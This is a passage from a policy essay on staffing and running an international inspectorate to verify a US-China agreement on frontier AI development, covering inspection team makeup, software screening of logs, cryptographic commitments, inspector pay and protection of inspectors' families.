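| Four Americans | High | Unlikely to shield China, but might exaggerate | High | Fast while relations are good |
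| Two mixed pairs, each with one American and one Chinese | High | Each side checks the other, but they may disagree | High | Quick to send, slow to report |
| Four third-country nationals | Lower, unless one is an agent or close to Washington | Depends on their countries' ties | Limited by a small pool | Slow to recruit, then fast |
| Third-country leader and reader, one American, one Chinese | Lower, if only the reader sees research secrets | Both sides watch, and the leader decides | Good, if the reader is good | Moderate |

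Sending four Americans to Hangzhou resembles the rule under which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other. This could work for counting chips, but if the team read research logs, China would in effect be showing those logs to the American government.

Mixed pairs make it harder to invent a breach, because a Chinese colleague has seen the same evidence. They do almost nothing to prevent leaks, since one American with a good memory can take home as much information as four could. The Chinese members also work in their own country, within easy reach of its police, and a report against China needs their signatures. If they refuse to sign, outsiders cannot tell whether they disagree with the report or are afraid.

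A team of third-country nationals avoids that problem, and Beijing can show it more than it would show Americans. But neither rival has its own inspector on the team. If the team clears the site, Washington has to trust four people it does not control, and it may reasonably ask whether they would recognise a violation.

The fourth team gives each member a different job. The leader, who might be Indian or Swiss, runs the visit and writes the report. The third-country reader examines code and logs. The American and Chinese members check that the team went to the right building, that nobody swapped the records and that the reader had enough time. They can attach written comments to the report, but they do not see the research.

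This separation of roles reduces leakage. If the American could see what the reader sees, the team would be no safer for China than a team of four Americans. The Chinese member is also safer than in a mixed pair, because only the leader is responsible for the finding.

Relying on one reader is a weakness, because a reader who is an agent of Beijing could leave a breach in Hangzhou unreported. Adding a second reader from a different country would prevent a lone agent from deciding the result, but it would also double the agent's chance of being on each visit, from 5 to 10 percent. Over 50 visits, the agent would then be more than 99 percent likely to see something secret.

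A second reader protects against a false report but makes a leak more likely. One reader may be enough for a routine visit, since a missed violation might be found at the next visit. When one government has accused the other of a breach, a wrong answer could destroy the agreement, so a second reader is worth the added risk of a leak.

If mixed pairs or rival nationals counted the chips, the inspectorate could reserve its third-country readers for research records. With 20 such readers and 50 visits a year, each reader would make two or three visits annually, or five if every visit needed two readers.

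The two countries could make access easier by keeping military equipment out of the buildings that inspectors visit, as Harack and colleagues advise. If a data centre in Virginia also held defence computers, Washington would have a good reason to keep inspectors out of much of it.

### Letting software read first

An inspector who is also an agent can remember only what they have read, so using software to screen records first would limit what they could pass on. Developers already keep detailed records of experiments, and AI Frontiers reports that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. If a visit covered 200,000 messages and log entries, software could search all of them inside the developer's building and pass 1,000 suspicious ones to the inspector. The inspector would also check a small random sample of the other 199,000 for missed violations, and the rest would stay unread.

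Both governments would have to trust the software, and each would worry about who had supplied it, as Iraq had reason to worry about UNSCOM's relay stations. They could start by examining the code together. Each would then hide 100 invented violations in a set of test records, without telling the other what they were, and both would see what share of the 200 the software found. Before every visit, inspectors would check that the developer was running the version the governments had tested.

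The software would probably catch a smaller share of real violations, because a government that has examined the code knows what it looks for and can tell its researchers to avoid certain words or to record a banned experiment as routine work. Harack and colleagues' best practices include a partial remedy, which is to keep the verification system open to both sides but the content of the tests secret. The inspectorate could change the search questions before each visit and show them to neither government. It would still have to replace the software regularly, and each replacement would need to be tested again.

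Harack and colleagues also describe cryptographic commitments, which let an inspector check a few records and have more confidence in the rest. The developer runs each record through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, then gives the inspectorate the strings but keeps the records. Nobody can work out a record from its string, and changing even one character of the record would produce a different string. Months later, inspectors choose some strings at random, and the developer has to show them the matching records.

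Say a developer has submitted strings for 10,000 computing jobs and later alters 100 of the records to hide a banned project. Inspectors who open 300 records at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that no longer matches its string. They would read 3 percent of the records, and the developer could not know in advance which ones.

The method shows only that a record has not changed since the developer submitted the string, so it would not catch a developer who wrote a false record in the first place. To catch that, the inspectorate would need evidence from the chips themselves, perhaps signed with a secret digital key built into each chip. Harack and colleagues caution that serious doubts remain about how secure such keys are.

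People would still have to do some of the work, because software that searches logs will not detect that a corridor is shorter than the floor plan shows, or that an engineer becomes nervous when somebody mentions a certain project. Human readers would also have to decide what a flagged record means. Even so, software could cut what each reader sees from a company's whole research history to a few hundred pages, so the spy who eventually joins the inspectorate would have much less to take home.

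### Pay, relatives and leaving the job

Readers would be expensive because frontier AI developers pay far more than existing inspectorates do. If each hardware inspector earned $150,000 a year and each reader $1 million, salaries would total $39 million for the inspectors and $40 million for the readers, who would make up about 13 percent of the staff. Some hardware inspectors would resent the gap, but paying everyone the same would either cost $300 million a year or attract no good readers.

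The inspectorate would pay the same salaries to every nationality, and no government or company could add to them. If Beijing took back part of a Chinese inspector's salary, as Moscow did with many of its citizens at the UN, the inspectorate would treat that as a breach.

Each reader serves for four years, so about ten leave every year. For two years after leaving, they may not work for either government, for an AI developer or for a contractor to one. The inspectorate pays their full salary for those two years but stops if they break the rule. About 20 former readers would be drawing this salary at any time, which adds $20 million and brings the annual bill to $99 million.

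Paying readers to stay out of AI development for two years after they leave the inspectorate would remove the temptation to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there next month. It would not stop a former reader from describing a training method in private, and the inspectorate would probably never find out. The readers' skills could also go out of date, so the inspectorate could let them teach or publish research on unrelated subjects.

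The rule would also stop governments from lending readers and taking them straight back. Hardware inspectors learn less, so six months might be long enough for them, and governments could lend some.

Money matters less to an inspector who is afraid for their family. In September 2026, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report relaying Bloomberg's findings, described a new requirement that the spouses and children of some Chinese AI and chip executives get official approval even for short trips abroad. It was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered. Still, a Chinese inspector whose children could not leave the country would think hard before helping with a report that embarrassed Beijing.

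Inspectors could also face trouble when they returned home. Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The authorities can also bar people who break the law abroad from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. An official who wanted to punish an inspector might describe an honest report as a threat to technological security.

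Foreign inspectors might have similar worries. Chong also mentioned Min Zin, an American political analyst whom the Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June. Washington said China was holding Min Zin improperly, while Beijing said Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. Chinese researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew. An inspector's laptop could contain notes on an American developer or the names of people who had spoken in confidence.

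The agreement could require both governments to let inspectors leave at any time, not to interfere with their devices, and never to punish them for their official work. Spouses and children could move to the headquarters country before the job began and stay for two years after it ended. If a panel found that a government had broken these promises, that government could lose some of its 30 unexplained refusals. This penalty would at least take effect quickly.

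Parents, brothers and sisters who stayed behind would be much harder to protect. If a relative in Wuhan faced a tax inspection or lost a promotion after an inspector reported on a developer in Hangzhou, a panel abroad could rarely prove that the two were connected. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by keeping secret which reader had examined which records. It could also let inspectors withdraw from a visit without giving a reason, so that someone under pressure could step aside before having to choose between protecting their family and reporting truthfully.
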